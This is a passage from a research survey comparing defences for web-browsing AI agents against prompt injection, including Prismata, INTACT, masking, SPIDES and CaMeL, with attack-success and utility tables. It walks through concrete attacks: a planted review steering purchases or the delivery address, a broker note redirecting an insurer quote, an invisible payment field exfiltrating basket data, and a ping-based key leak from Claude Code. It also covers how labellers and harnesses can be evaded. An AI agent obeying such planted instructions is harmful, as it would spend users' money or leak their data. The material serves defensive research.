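Meng et al. and Nikolić et al. also found WASP's original attacks too weak to test their defences. Seip et al. add that an agent may seem to resist an injection only because following it would take too much work. A low attack success rate against an undefended agent may therefore reflect this effort as much as the agent's caution.

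The team also tested adaptive versions of the pop-ups on 20 WebArena tasks. Against an undefended agent, the shortcut attack succeeded in 100% of tasks, fake completion in 65% and ignore instruction in 85%. With Prismata, none of the three attacks succeeded in any task. Twenty tasks are too few to establish a very low success rate, however. If the tasks were independent, a true rate of up to about 14% for any one attack would still be reasonably compatible with no successes.

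Two of the adaptive attacks also succeeded less often against the undefended agent than the fixed versions had (65% vs. 92.5% and 85% vs. 100%). The smaller set of tasks may explain this. Even so, these tests are much weaker than the automated searches that Nasr and colleagues used to break earlier defences. A serious adaptive attacker would look for pages with weak cues and try to mislead Prismata's action gate there, instead of just rewriting a pop-up.

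### Checking the labels against an expert

The pop-up results don't directly measure whether Prismata labels pages correctly, so an expert in web security and development labelled 20 page observations by hand, four from each of five WebArena sites. Each observation took about an hour to label. The team then compared which elements the harness would let through under the expert's labels and under labels from six models.

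Precision is the share of elements admitted under the model's labels that the expert would also admit. Recall is the share of elements the expert would admit that are also admitted under the model's labels. Low precision weakens security, and low recall withholds elements the agent may need.

All six models had precision above 93%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, at 98.69%, but its recall was only 82.69%, so it hid more than a sixth of what the expert would have kept. Its recall was lowest on the map site, where pages have few elements, so each disagreement counts for more. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 95.14%. The open models, including Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.5, tended to hide too much.

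A model can achieve high precision without excluding anything if the expert would admit most of the page. If a page has 200 elements and the expert would admit 190, a model that admitted all 200 would have 95% precision despite letting through all ten elements the expert wanted to keep out. GPT-5.4-nano's recall shows that it wasn't admitting everything, but at its precision, 200 admitted elements would still include two or three that the expert would have rejected. Those might be harmless lines of text, but one could be the button T. needs.

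The team acknowledges that an average over many elements can't rule out one dangerous mistake. The 20 observations contained no attacks, so they test how well models classify ordinary pages. Only the argument about critical paths addresses attempts to mislead the models. One expert did all the labelling, and nobody measured how often another expert would have agreed.

### Time and money

Prismata makes many extra model calls because it judges controls and containers along a large number of paths. The team measured this overhead on the same 20 WebArena tasks.

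| Requests over 20 tasks | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Web agent | 1,650 seconds | 1,781 seconds |
| Policy model | – | 459 seconds |
| Action gate | – | 1,098 seconds |
| Biba parsing | – | 790 seconds |
| Total request time | 1,650 seconds | 4,128 seconds |
| Cost, with caching | $1.105 | $1.623 |

Total request time rose by a factor of 2.5, but the user's wait should increase by less because Prismata sends some requests in parallel. The cost per task rose 47%, from about 5.5 to 8.1 cents.

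The price is this low only because Prismata reuses earlier work. Many sites build their pages from a few templates, so a review usually has the same path on the steel kettle's page as on the copper kettle's. Prismata can label that path once and apply the label to both pages. This caching saved $2.92 over the 20 tasks, so the total would have been about $4.55 without it. The first visit to a site will cost more than later ones.

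Reuse also has a security drawback. If the labeller mistakes a seller's description for the shop's own text, the harness can repeat that error on every product page with the same layout. An attacker who finds the error on one page may be able to exploit it on thousands.

### How far Prismata follows Biba

Biba's rules apply to a subject, and Prismata has two that matter, the labeller and the agent. They get very different protection.

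The labeller closely resembles Biba's model. It labels each layer of the page before reading the layers below, so less trustworthy text can't raise the label of anything above it. The label can fall but never rise down a path, much as a subject's level does under Biba's low-water-mark policy. T.'s review also can't affect the labels on another branch, because the labeller never sees the two together.

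The agent gets no such protection from what it reads. If the policy keeps reviews, the harness puts T.'s text into the agent's context next to the shop's own, and the agent can still click "Add to basket" afterwards. Reading the review doesn't lower the agent's integrity level or trigger an approval request. This is closer to Biba's ring policy, which lets a subject read anything and relies on it to handle untrusted data safely. Only a policy that removes all untrusted content would come close to Biba's strict integrity policy.

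Prismata improves on the plain ring policy by shrinking the set of things the agent can change. Let $C(r)$ be the set of controls the agent may use on the shop page when T.'s review is $r$. In Cases 1 and 2, for any two reviews $r$ and $r'$,

$$C(r) = C(r').$$

T. can't add a control to the set, however persuasive the review is, but can still influence which permitted controls the agent uses and what it does with them. The false recall notice works as well as before because the agent uses the same buttons to buy the copper kettle as the steel one.

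T. could also target what the agent types. Checkout may include a box for a new delivery address, and the action gate might let the agent fill it in because some purchases legitimately need it. If T.'s review then persuades the agent to enter T.'s address, the user pays for a kettle that goes to T. Ownership and capability labels determine which boxes the agent can fill in, but they don't restrict what it types there. A checkout procedure that accepts only the user's saved address would stop this. A context label of the kind SPIDES uses would also stop it if the user noticed the problem in the approval request.

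In his 1977 report, Biba also wanted each program to have only as much privilege as its job required, and he divided information into compartments by function, such as logistics and budgeting. The action gate similarly separates the controls for buying a kettle from those for changing an account. But Biba left people outside the system to assign levels, while Prismata has a language model assign them, so Prismata's guarantees depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the rules.

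The claim that every action targets a labelled element doesn't hold when the agent can open a web address directly, because an address isn't an element on the page. The agent had no command for this in the main WebArena tests, but it had one in the WASP tests, and commercial browser agents often need one. A harness that allows the command needs a separate check on where the agent may go, such as Chrome's origin sets.

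### Content that looks like the site's own

Iqbal objects that Prismata, like Untrusted Content Masking, doesn't record who wrote what. Its labeller relies on cues in the page's code. An advertiser's script can insert text into the shop's page, and if it uses a container with a name like `box-7`, the code may contain no cue that anyone but the shop wrote the text. T. doesn't need to deceive the model in this case, because the page lacks the information needed to identify the author.

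Iqbal also argues that relying on a model's judgment for labels brings back the problem that the labels should solve. This objection seems too strong for attacks covered by Cases 1 and 2, where the model decides before it can see the planted text. It applies better to ordinary mistakes and to Case 3. Either kind of error is serious because, as Iqbal points out, a single model still plans using everything that gets through. One missed paragraph can influence how the model uses any permitted control on the page.

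WebArena gives little idea of how often this would happen. Iqbal notes that self-hosted test sites lack the live advertisers and other outside parties that make it hard to tell who wrote what on real pages. The Prismata team inserted pop-ups as attacks, but the sites were otherwise tidy.

Prismata also works only on text. An agent that reads screenshots could see instructions inside an image even if the harness had labelled every text element correctly. The harness would have to hide the matching parts of the screenshot too. A script can also change the page in the short time between Prismata's capture and the agent's click. Undefended agents have the same problem, but with Prismata a label may also describe an element that has since changed.

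The team would welcome standard labels from site developers, which could replace the model's guesses where available. On the shop page, a label from the operator would establish who wrote `box-7`, but the agent could still read T.'s recall notice and buy the copper kettle.

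## INTACT: recording who wrote each element and deciding on one at a time

The browser could have identified who wrote `box-7`, because it ran the script that put the box on the page. INTACT, which Iqbal released in October 2026, records who wrote each element as the page loads. It also has the model decide on one element at a time, so text in one element can't directly influence what the agent does with another. Sites don't have to label anything, and INTACT runs on unmodified Chromium.

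### How an advertiser's text comes to count as the shop's

Suppose the shop's page includes a script from an advertising company. The browser downloads the script from the advertiser's server but runs it as part of the shop's page. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains that including a script counts as trusting it, so the browser gives the script all the page's privileges. The script can then add a button anywhere on the page. The DOM keeps no record of where the button came from, and the browser's origin rules treat it as the shop's.

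Even if the advertiser's script is not malicious, it may pass on text that somebody else submitted, and an agent will read that text as the shop's own. The origin sets that Google designed for Chrome don't prevent this because they hide only whole frames.

### Finding the script behind an element

Before any of the page's code runs, INTACT inserts a script that wraps the functions other scripts use to create and change elements. When the advertiser's script creates an element, the wrapper checks the call stack (the browser's list of functions currently running) and records the nearest script on it as the element's creator. It also records scripts that change an element's text or attributes, or that attach a listener (code that runs on an event such as a click).

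INTACT combines these records with the DOM and the accessibility information in a representation called GENTREE, which has one entry per element. The entry for a button in `box-7` might look roughly like this:

```
element      button "Claim your free kettle"
document     shop.example (first party)
created by   ads.example/loader.js (third party)
actions      click
effects      may open a page or send a request
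```

The first party is the site the user is visiting, and third parties are everyone else. INTACT tells them apart by domain name. If it can't identify the script behind a change, it treats the element as untrusted. This happened for 1.58% of the elements that scripts created or changed on the pages Iqbal collected. INTACT identified the correct author in all 24 test cases where the author was known.

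*AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018), a paper on ad blocking, documents some of the known weaknesses of call stacks. Some code doesn't appear on the stack under its own name, and a hostile script may find a copy of a function that nobody has wrapped. INTACT handles one of the cases that AdGraph lists, code that a script generates as it runs. But INTACT's wrappers have no more privileges than the page's own scripts, so those scripts could tamper with them. Iqbal assumes that they don't. Building the same recording into the browser would remove the need for that assumption. AdGraph did this and still loaded pages faster than standard Chromium on 42% of sites.

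Crediting the nearest script can also be wrong when one company's code calls another's. If the shop draws its own price list with a library hosted elsewhere, the prices count as third-party. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An advertiser's script could call a library on the shop's server, and INTACT would record the advertiser's text as the shop's.

### What 1,270 live pages contained

In September 2026 Iqbal loaded the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites, with their live advertisements and other outside content, and compared INTACT's records with the browser's own information. Without INTACT, an element looks third-party only if it is in a third party's frame or loads something, such as an image, from a third party.

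| Average share of a page's elements that are third-party | Browser alone | With INTACT's records |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,270 pages | 10.0% | 22.7% |
| Shopping sites | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| News sites | 18.3% | 34.3% |

Across all pages combined, the browser alone missed 58.7% of third-party elements, and it missed at least one on 86% of pages. Many of the missed elements were ones an agent could use. The browser missed 90.3% of the third-party elements an agent could type into and 92.2% of those that could submit a form.

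These figures somewhat overstate the amount of foreign text. INTACT counts an element as third-party even if an outside script only attached a listener to it, so an analytics company that counts clicks on "Add to basket" would make that button third-party. It also counts some of a site's own material as third-party, because it treats `samsclubimages.com` and `samsclub.com` as separate parties even though they belong to the same company.

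Iqbal uses the results to argue that Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata can miss text written by outside scripts. He points out that one wrong label raised the attack success rate against masking from 0% to 6%.

The criticism is fair, but the 58.7% is the error rate of the browser's origin information, which neither system relies on, so it doesn't measure how often the criticism applies. An owner can label an advertising slot regardless of which script fills it, and the labeller in *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) can recognise an inserted advertisement if its container's name suggests what it is. Iqbal didn't run either system on the 1,270 pages, so nobody knows how much they would have missed.

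### What an element can do

GENTREE also lists what an agent can do with each element and what those actions might lead to. INTACT works this out from 76 rules based on HTML and accessibility standards, plus 14 that adjust the result for an element's surroundings. For example, it treats text inside a link as clickable, and it allows no actions on a disabled button. Some sites define their own element types in scripts, and INTACT won't act on these unless the markup declares a role such as "button".

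INTACT divides possible effects into local changes that the browser can undo, external effects such as sending a request, and effects that can't be determined from the markup. Typing into a third party's frame counts as external because the third party can read the text immediately, whereas SPIDES assumes that typing has no effect until the agent submits the form. INTACT's rules don't account for what a request does at the shop, so they can classify adding a kettle to the basket and paying for it the same way.

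### One decision per element

Suppose a page has $n$ elements, and $x_i$ is the markup and text of element $i$. An ordinary planner gives the model $M$ the user's request $u$ and the whole page, $M(u, x_1, \dots, x_n)$, so T.'s review can affect every step of the plan. INTACT calls the model separately for each element:

$$d_i = M(u, x_i, h_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the decision on element $i$, and $h_i$ is a log of earlier decisions. Ordinary code writes the log and leaves out all text from the page. If the user asks the agent to search the shop for steel kettles, the call for the search button contains roughly this:

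```
request    Search the shop for steel kettles
log        1. type on input, 2 elements back, same form
form       inside a form that started 2 elements back
element    <button aria-label="Search"></button>
```

The log shows that the agent has just filled in a box in the same form, which is enough to suggest that it should now click this button. The model decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or select an option. The model never names an element. The harness attaches the decision to the element in that call, so T.'s review can't be used to request a click on "Place order".

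Each call starts with a fresh context, which avoids the label creep of a long session. Only the log passes from call to call, and T. can influence it somewhat. If T. gets the model to click something, the next call's log will include a click. INTACT in effect endorses the log on the grounds that a list of actions and element types can't carry an instruction. That seems reasonable, although T. could still use the log to confuse later decisions.

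Going through a large page element by element would take thousands of model calls, so INTACT first splits the markup into chunks of about 1,500 characters. The model checks each chunk for anything relevant to the task. If several qualify, it picks one, and the planner goes through that chunk element by element. Because the model reads whole chunks at this first stage, planted text can send the planner to the wrong part of the page. Iqbal accepts this because such an attack can stop a task but can't control which action the agent takes.

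The harness then checks the finished plan. It rejects any step that the element's abilities don't allow, such as a click on a heading outside any link, and requests the user's approval before acting on any third-party element. First-party elements need no approval, even for a purchase. Requiring approval before every external effect would interrupt the user at about 48% of the steps in ordinary plans.

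### A planted note among insurance quotes

Iqbal built a comparison site to trace one attack from start to finish. Four insurers each supply a quote through a script from their own domain. Insurer B's script is not malicious, but it also displays promotional text from brokers. The user has asked the agent to open Insurer A's quote. An attacker who controls only the promotional text adds a request that AI assistants open Insurer B's quote instead.

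An ordinary planner read the whole page and opened Insurer B's quote. INTACT's planner read the note only when deciding what to do with the note itself, which had nothing to click. Its plan opened only Insurer A's quote.

The attacker could instead add a link to Insurer B's quote, with text asking the agent to click it. The model might choose the link, since it would be deciding on the link itself. But Insurer B's script created the link, so the harness would ask the user first. By the same rule, it would ask before opening the quote the user wanted, because Insurer A's script created that quote.

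The protection depends on how the site is built. If the comparison site's own script fetched the insurers' text and displayed it, INTACT would record everything as first-party. Iqbal suggests marking a script as tainted once it has received data from a third party, but hasn't built this.

In a second example, a payment company's card form sits in a frame on a shop's checkout page. The company adds an invisible field asking for the names of the items in the basket, which the browser normally prevents the company from seeing. The ordinary planner typed them in along with the card details. INTACT's planner couldn't, because the call for the invisible field didn't contain the basket. The user still had to approve the payment steps, since the whole form belongs to a third party.

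### Attacks on a model told to obey

The main test used GPT-6 Luna, a cheap, lower-tier model that OpenAI had released that month, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 of the live pages and instructed Luna to follow any planted instructions, even against the user's request. The results therefore show what each planner lets a model do when it follows planted instructions, not how often Luna would normally follow them.

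About half the attacks were requests for the agent to click another element on the page. Iqbal calls these outbound. The rest, called inbound, were text boxes with requests for the agent to copy data from the page into them. Iqbal put half of each kind directly in the site's page, as a third party's script might, and the other half in a third party's frame. The table combines the paper's separate results for attacks on the site and on other third parties.

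| Attack | Tests | Whole-page planner followed it | It got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound, in the page | 272 | 72.4% | 0.7% |
| Outbound, in a frame | 273 | 75.8% | 2.2% |
| Inbound, in the page | 273 | 79.1% | 43.6% |
| Inbound, in a frame | 273 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| All | 1,091 | 73.1% | 12.8% |

For both planners, Iqbal counted an attack if the plan included a step on an element the attacker had inserted, or if a call that had read an outbound attack returned a click on the attack's target. The ordinary planner's steps go ahead, so its 73.1% is an attack success rate. INTACT's total isn't a success rate, because each step still has to pass the harness, which has the element recorded as third-party and at most sends the user an approval request.

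Even the 12.8% figure overstates how often attackers achieved their goals against INTACT. In eight of the 140 attacks behind it, the planner clicked the planted note, and the harness would reject those clicks because a note doesn't respond to them. The other 132 were inbound attacks, and in most of them the planner chose the attacker's "Continue" button because it looked like the next step of a form. None of the inbound attacks got the data, whereas the ordinary planner copied it in 63.2% of them.

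Both totals come from a single run per page, so chance affected them. Iqbal reran 20 of the 294 attacks that had failed against the ordinary planner, twice each, and the planner followed 18 of them at least once. Iqbal did not rerun the attacks that failed against INTACT, so its 12.8% could also rise with more attempts. Iqbal also did not use an automated search for wording that would work against INTACT, such as more tempting button text.

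On the same tasks without attacks, INTACT's plans would have triggered no approval requests in 979 of 1,091 cases. Of the other 112, more than half involved cookie notices run by outside companies, and 22 involved the site's own material on a second domain. A user who often approves such requests might not look closely at an attacker's "Continue" button.

### Where the 3.7% comes from

Iqbal reports that isolation disrupts 3.7% of tasks. To get this figure, Luna wrote realistic tasks for the pages, and each planner planned one task per page with no attack present. Luna then judged whether the elements in each plan offered what the task required.

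| Luna's verdict on the plan | Whole-page planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 647 tasks (59.3%) | 613 tasks (56.2%) |
| Inappropriate | 54 (4.9%) | 109 (10.0%) |
| Uncertain | 390 (35.7%) | 369 (33.8%) |

The 3.7% figure represents the 40 tasks out of 1,091 in which Luna rated the ordinary plan appropriate and INTACT's plan inappropriate. Those 40 exclude every task with an uncertain verdict on either plan. Luna reached a verdict on both plans in only 611 tasks, and 40 is 6.5% of those. INTACT also had about twice as many inappropriate plans overall. When Luna compared the two plans directly, it found that they offered different functions in 16.1% of tasks.

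None of these numbers is a task completion rate, because Iqbal never carried out the plans. Luna's input listed the elements each plan used, but not what the agent would do with them or type. Many of the uncertain verdicts concerned what would happen on a later page. Luna had also generated both sets of plans, so it was judging its own output.

INTACT's plans were about twice as long as the ordinary ones, and Luna had instructions not to reject a plan just for having extra elements. More than half of the extra steps would have changed nothing, for example because the harness would reject them, but 1,017 took routes that the ordinary plans didn't. On one travel site, INTACT's plan filled in an unneeded search box and clicked several links to tour pages. If the agent followed such a plan, the first link could take it away from the page before it reached the remaining steps.

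INTACT's plans also lacked 530 of the ordinary planner's 1,752 steps. About half of these were outside the chunk INTACT had chosen, and 150 dealt with cookie notices and similar dialogs. Only 108 involved elements that INTACT's planner had considered but decided on differently, so choosing chunks better might recover more steps than giving the model more context.

### Fifty-five calls for one page

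| Median per task, September 2026 pages | Whole-page planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 55 |
| Planning time | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |
| Cost | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |

The cost doubles rather than rising further because most of the calls are short and begin with the same instructions, which OpenAI charges less to process again. The delay is a bigger problem. These times cover planning for a single page, so a purchase that went through five similar pages would take about seven minutes of planning. The figures also exclude seven pages on which INTACT took more than 15 minutes.

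Most of the delay comes from going through the elements in order, because each decision could change the log for the next one. But 88% of the elements turn out not to be needed and leave the log unchanged, so INTACT could decide on a whole chunk at once and redo only the elements that follow each chosen step. Iqbal estimates that this would reduce the median to 12.5 seconds and add about $0.0014 per task, but hasn't implemented it.

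### A kettle the agent can't compare

Suppose the user asks for the steel kettle if it costs less than $40. The call for "Add to basket" contains the request, the log and the button, but not the price, so the model can't check the condition. Choosing the cheapest of several kettles fails for the same reason. Iqbal acknowledges that the planner can't compare values across elements. Some of the test tasks may have required this, since Iqbal asked Luna for tasks such as finding the cheapest option and opening it. The paper doesn't report results for those tasks separately.

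The same limit stops T.'s false recall notice from working. The model reads the notice when it decides on the review, but the notice can't affect its decision on either kettle. A true recall notice would have no effect either. As with Biba's strict policy, the agent is protected from the reviews because it can't use them to choose a kettle.

An agent using INTACT also can't copy data from the page, because INTACT's plans contain none of it. For example, the agent couldn't look up an order number in one place and type it in another unless the user had included the number in the request. Each plan covers one page, and Iqbal treats attacks that span several pages, like the one on Comet, as out of scope.

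INTACT's records show which company's script created an element, so they don't help with T.'s review if the shop's own server sends it. No outside script is involved in that case, and the review counts as first-party. Masking, as Nikolić and colleagues define it, would still hide the review. INTACT would catch the advertiser's text in `box-7`, which a masking label might miss, but its only defense against T.'s review is isolation.

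Isolation works as long as T. wants the agent to act on something outside the review. Suppose the shop allows links in reviews, and T. adds one labelled "Required before checkout" that leads to T.'s own site. The call for that link contains T.'s words and the user's request, and clicking is one of the link's abilities. If the model chooses to click, INTACT's rules let the harness do so without asking, because the link counts as the shop's.

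Iqbal didn't test attacks in content that the site itself serves. The closest test placed the inbound attack directly in the page. That attack got through the planner 43.6% of the time, but the harness would still have asked the user. Here the harness wouldn't ask. Once the agent arrived at T.'s site, T.'s pages would also be the first party, which INTACT assumes is honest.

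## What the labels cost in finished tasks, approvals and errors

All the systems so far finish fewer tasks, interrupt the user or take longer in exchange for security. The table compares eight of them using their developers' own test results. Google has published no comparable figures for Chrome.

| System | Who supplies the labels | What the labels mark | Does the acting model read untrusted text? | What the harness restricts | Security result | Utility result |
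|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Tool developers | Fields in tool results | Only after opening a variable | Tool calls that untrusted data may have influenced | 0 successful injections, against 152 undefended (AgentDojo, GPT-4o) | 59.0% of office tasks, against 75.0% |
| CaMeL | An interpreter, from each value's source | Values in a program | No | Tool calls whose arguments fail a policy | 0 successful injections within its threat model (AgentDojo, o3) | 77% of tasks, against 84% |
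| SOPGuard | The harness, with help from the agent's model | Text, by origin | Yes | Typing one site's data into another | Violation rate of 0.00 (SOPBench) | No significant change on four benchmarks |
| ceLLMate | Site owners | Requests to the server | Yes | Requests outside the task's policy | 12 of 12 scripted attacks blocked (GitLab) | Not measured |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Site owners | Page elements | No, only typed answers | What the agent can see | 0% of attacks, against 17% (modified WASP, Claude Sonnet 4) | About the same as undefended (ten test sites) |
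| SPIDES | Site owners | Page elements | Only after revealing a variable | Actions that untrusted text may have influenced, and some data flows | 0% of attacks (MicroNet, five models) | 67.1–86.1% of tasks, against 58.2–91.1% |
| Prismata | A language model | Page elements, by owner | Yes, if the task needs it | Controls outside the task or inside strangers' content | 0.7% of attacks, against 85.5% (WebArena pop-ups, GPT-5.4-mini) | 26.6% of tasks, against 29.9% |
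| INTACT | The harness, from records of scripts | Page elements, by author | Yes, one element at a time | Steps on third-party elements without approval | 12.8% of attacks got past the planner, against 73.1% (live pages, GPT-6 Luna) | 3.7% of tasks disrupted |

### Why the figures don't rank the systems

Six of the eight systems stopped every attack their developers counted, but the systems faced different attackers. Zverev and colleagues replaced the model's choices with the attacker's as soon as a planted instruction reached the model, and Iqbal told the model to obey such instructions. Villa and Tan let an ordinary model decide whether to click a pop-up. So Prismata's 0.7% isn't necessarily better than INTACT's 12.8%, especially as INTACT's figure includes steps the harness would still have stopped or asked the user about.

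The results depend just as much on how success is defined. SOPGuard's violation rate was 0.00 when only leaks between sites counted, but it let through more than half the attacks on MicroNet, where unwanted purchases and leaks within a site also count.

The same defence can look more or less useful on one benchmark depending on the model. Without a defence, 97.6% of MicroNet's instruction injections succeeded with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 58.0% with Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps because Anthropic's safety filters ended some runs early. SOPGuard lowered the success rate by about 38 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 59.2%, but by only about three with Claude Opus 5.5, to 54.8%.

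Utility figures have the same problem. Masking barely reduced task completion on the ten sites its developers built, but reduced it by 9 to 45 percentage points on MicroNet, depending on the model. Part of that gap arises because the MicroNet test lacked the fallback that lets a user approve text answers. MicroNet is the closest to a common test, since it covers three of the eight systems, but the SPIDES team built it.

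### Biba's policies and the tasks that suffer

Biba's three policies explain the pattern of costs better than the headline figures do.

CaMeL and masking are closest to the strict policy, because the model that acts never reads untrusted text. They should have trouble when a task depends on the wording of untrusted text, or when that text determines what to do next. FIDES and SPIDES follow the low-water-mark policy and use hidden variables to delay the drop in trust. They should do well until the agent has to read something untrusted and then take a consequential action.

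SOPGuard, ceLLMate, Chrome and Prismata's main agent are closer to the ring policy. The agent keeps its authority after reading untrusted text, within the limits the harness sets. These designs should cause few tasks to fail, but they let an attacker do more. INTACT is strict between elements and close to the ring policy within each one, so it should fail when the agent has to compare elements.

MicroNet's separate results for two kinds of task support the prediction about strict policies. In 41 tasks, hidden data doesn't determine the agent's actions, though the agent may need to pass it on or report it. In the other 15, the agent has to use that data to decide what to do. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5.

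| Tasks completed | No defence | SPIDES | Masking | Masking with hidden text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data doesn't determine the action | 84.9% | 77.1% | 41.5% | 68.3% |
| Hidden data determines the action | 100% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 81.3% |

Ordinary masking can return "yes" or "no" to the agent, which is often enough for a decision, but it can't pass on a name or a message. The version with hidden text answers can pass on text, but the agent can't read that text to make a decision. With all five models, ordinary masking lost more in the first group than in the second. The two groups contain different tasks, so comparing defences within a row is more reliable than comparing rows.

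SPIDES did well in both rows partly because its low-water-mark rule triggers approval requests instead of making tasks fail, and the simulated user granted every request. The main tests of FIDES had no user to give approval, and the same rule nearly halved the number of banking tasks completed.

### Buying the best-reviewed kettle

Villa and Tan introduce Prismata with the example of a user who asks an agent to order a shop's best-reviewed bow. The equivalent task here is "buy the best-reviewed kettle under $40". This is hard for every policy because text written by strangers is supposed to determine what the user buys. The table applies each system's published rules to the kettle task.

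| System | How the purchase goes | What T. can do with one planted review |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, given named shop functions | A quarantined model scores the reviews and the program orders the winner, if the policy accepts an untrusted choice | Change the scores |
| FIDES, given the same functions | The agent reads the result, then needs approval to order | Get a bad choice in front of the user |
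| SPIDES | The agent reads the result, then needs approval for each click | Get a bad choice in front of the user |
| Masking | The agent asks about each review and orders without approval | Add one false score |
| SOPGuard | The agent reads the reviews and orders without approval | Cause any action within the shop |
| ceLLMate | The agent reads the reviews and may place one order up to $40 | Choose any item the policy allows |
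| Prismata | The agent reads the reviews and uses the purchase buttons | Choose the kettle, and perhaps the delivery address |
| INTACT | The agent can't compare the kettles | Little, unless the review contains a link |

Masking handles each review in a separate call, which limits T. to one score. In SPIDES, the agent can send many hidden reviews to a quarantined model in one call, so an instruction to favour one product could corrupt the whole comparison.

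However, making a separate call for each review would take 1,000 calls for twenty kettles with 50 reviews each, whereas masked agents on MicroNet averaged at most 34 calls per task. A practical agent would probably sample the reviews, which would give T. more influence if the sample included the planted one.

If the shop labels its own average star ratings as trusted, an agent using masking or SPIDES can read them and buy the highest-rated product without reading any reviews. Under Denning's rule, though, an average computed from strangers' ratings is untrusted, so the shop would be endorsing it by labeling it trusted. That is reasonable if the shop checks that reviewers bought the product and watches for fake accounts.

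Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews from Prismata's scope because they consider them a moderation problem that predates web agents. That's fair for a false five-star review, which would mislead people too, but less convincing for an instruction aimed at the scoring model, since a human shopper would ignore the instruction.

No label can remove T.'s influence entirely, because the user asked for reviews to affect the order. The designs differ in how much damage that influence can do, from the purchase of a bad $38 kettle to a hijacked account.

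### Why average accuracy hides the worst element

A labeller can hide or restrict something harmless (over-blocking), or leave something dangerous available (under-blocking). Over-blocking means the agent finishes fewer tasks and asks for more approvals, and an average measures this fairly well. If a harness hides 5% of the harmless text, the agent can usually manage with the rest.

Under-blocking is different because the attacker chooses where to write. Suppose a page has $n$ untrusted elements, and let $m_i = 1$ if the labeller misses element $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If $A$ is the set of elements the attacker can write in, then

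$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i, \qquad \text{attacker's opportunity} = \max_{i \in A} m_i.$$

If the labeller misses one element out of 100, the average error is 1%. But if T. can write in that element, T.'s opportunity is still 1, the same as if the labeller had missed all 100.

The F1 score treats the two errors alike, so it doesn't show which one a model makes more often. When Nikolić and colleagues tested inferred labels on GitLab, the model masked more than twice as many element types unnecessarily as it failed to mask when it should have, for an F1 score of 0.840. If the two error counts were swapped, the score would be the same, but the model would leave more than twice as many untrusted types visible.

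Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a gap of this kind. It asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but allowed `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out through the address lookup that `ping` triggers. The agent could have classified nearly every command correctly and still been open to this attack, which needed only one wrongly allowed command.

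### Removing labels that aren't needed

Some over-blocking comes from the context label, which assumes that everything the model has read influenced its next action. Sightline, a research tool, tries to identify inputs that had no influence, so that the harness can drop their labels. If $F$ is the set of inputs that affected an output, the output's label becomes

$$L_{\text{out}} = \bigsqcup_{i \in F} \ell(x_i)$$

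instead of the join over every input.

The tool reads the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small change in token $s$ can affect what one attention head passes to token $t$ by at most $a_{ts}\,c_{ts}$ times the size of the change, where $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight and $c_{ts}$ depends on the model's other internal values. If no route of attention connects an input to the output, small changes to that input don't affect the output.

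Real models give every input at least a little attention, though, and Xu and colleagues also prove that an input given very little attention can still decide the output. Sightline therefore can't prove that an input had no influence. Instead, it learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate real influence, then sets its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of real influences.

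In a test on 120 tool-call steps from AgentDojo, with Qwen3-8B as the agent and a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. The best of seven other methods removed 38.3%. Almost all the links between planted text and the attacker's actions kept their labels, and a policy like FIDES's blocked all 34 attack calls.

Sightline is a promising way to reduce approvals, and it adds only 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call. It works with closed models because an open model can read the same text and estimate which parts the closed model used. But 34 blocked calls are compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%. The 5% target is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the examples used to set the threshold. AgentDojo's attackers didn't know about Sightline, but T. could look for text that determines the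 output while receiving little attention. The second proof shows that such cases are possible.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar compromise for private data. Its system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and checks everything the agent writes or shares. When necessary, an isolated model compares the protected records with the proposed output, so that the agent can still share text that reveals none of them. In tests, 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked, and agents kept 72.4% utility on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The researchers weren't trying to stop prompt injection, so we can infer little about T.'s review from their results.

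### Grades of trust and grades of risk

Designers can also use several grades instead of only trusted and untrusted. Biba's model always allowed more than two levels. FIDES grades answers by how much information they can carry, while Prismata lets the agent operate some elements and only read others.

INTACT's results suggest that grading by risk could reduce approval requests by about a fifth. Steps on third-party elements made up 10.1% of the steps in harmless plans, and about a fifth of these had only local effects, which the browser can undo. None of the 140 attacks that got past the planner was purely local, so the harness could have asked only about steps with external or undetermined effects and still covered them all.

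An attacker who knew this rule would try to do damage that counts as local. INTACT's grades also don't distinguish a purchase from a harmless request, but sitemaps like ceLLMate's could, because they describe what each request does.

### Attackers who know the defence

In the June 2026 test of Progent by Narisetty and colleagues, an attack written with knowledge of the defence did no better than ordinary attacks. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the attack text was probably weak. Nobody has yet tried using the model's internals to search for stronger text.

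An attacker could look for a harmful action that the policy allows, try to corrupt a label, or try to win the user's approval. Narisetty and colleagues consider the initial assignment of labels an under-specified part of these systems. Most of the systems trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes a stranger's message into the request gives it the user's own authority. SPIDES also has this weakness because it labels the whole prompt as trusted.

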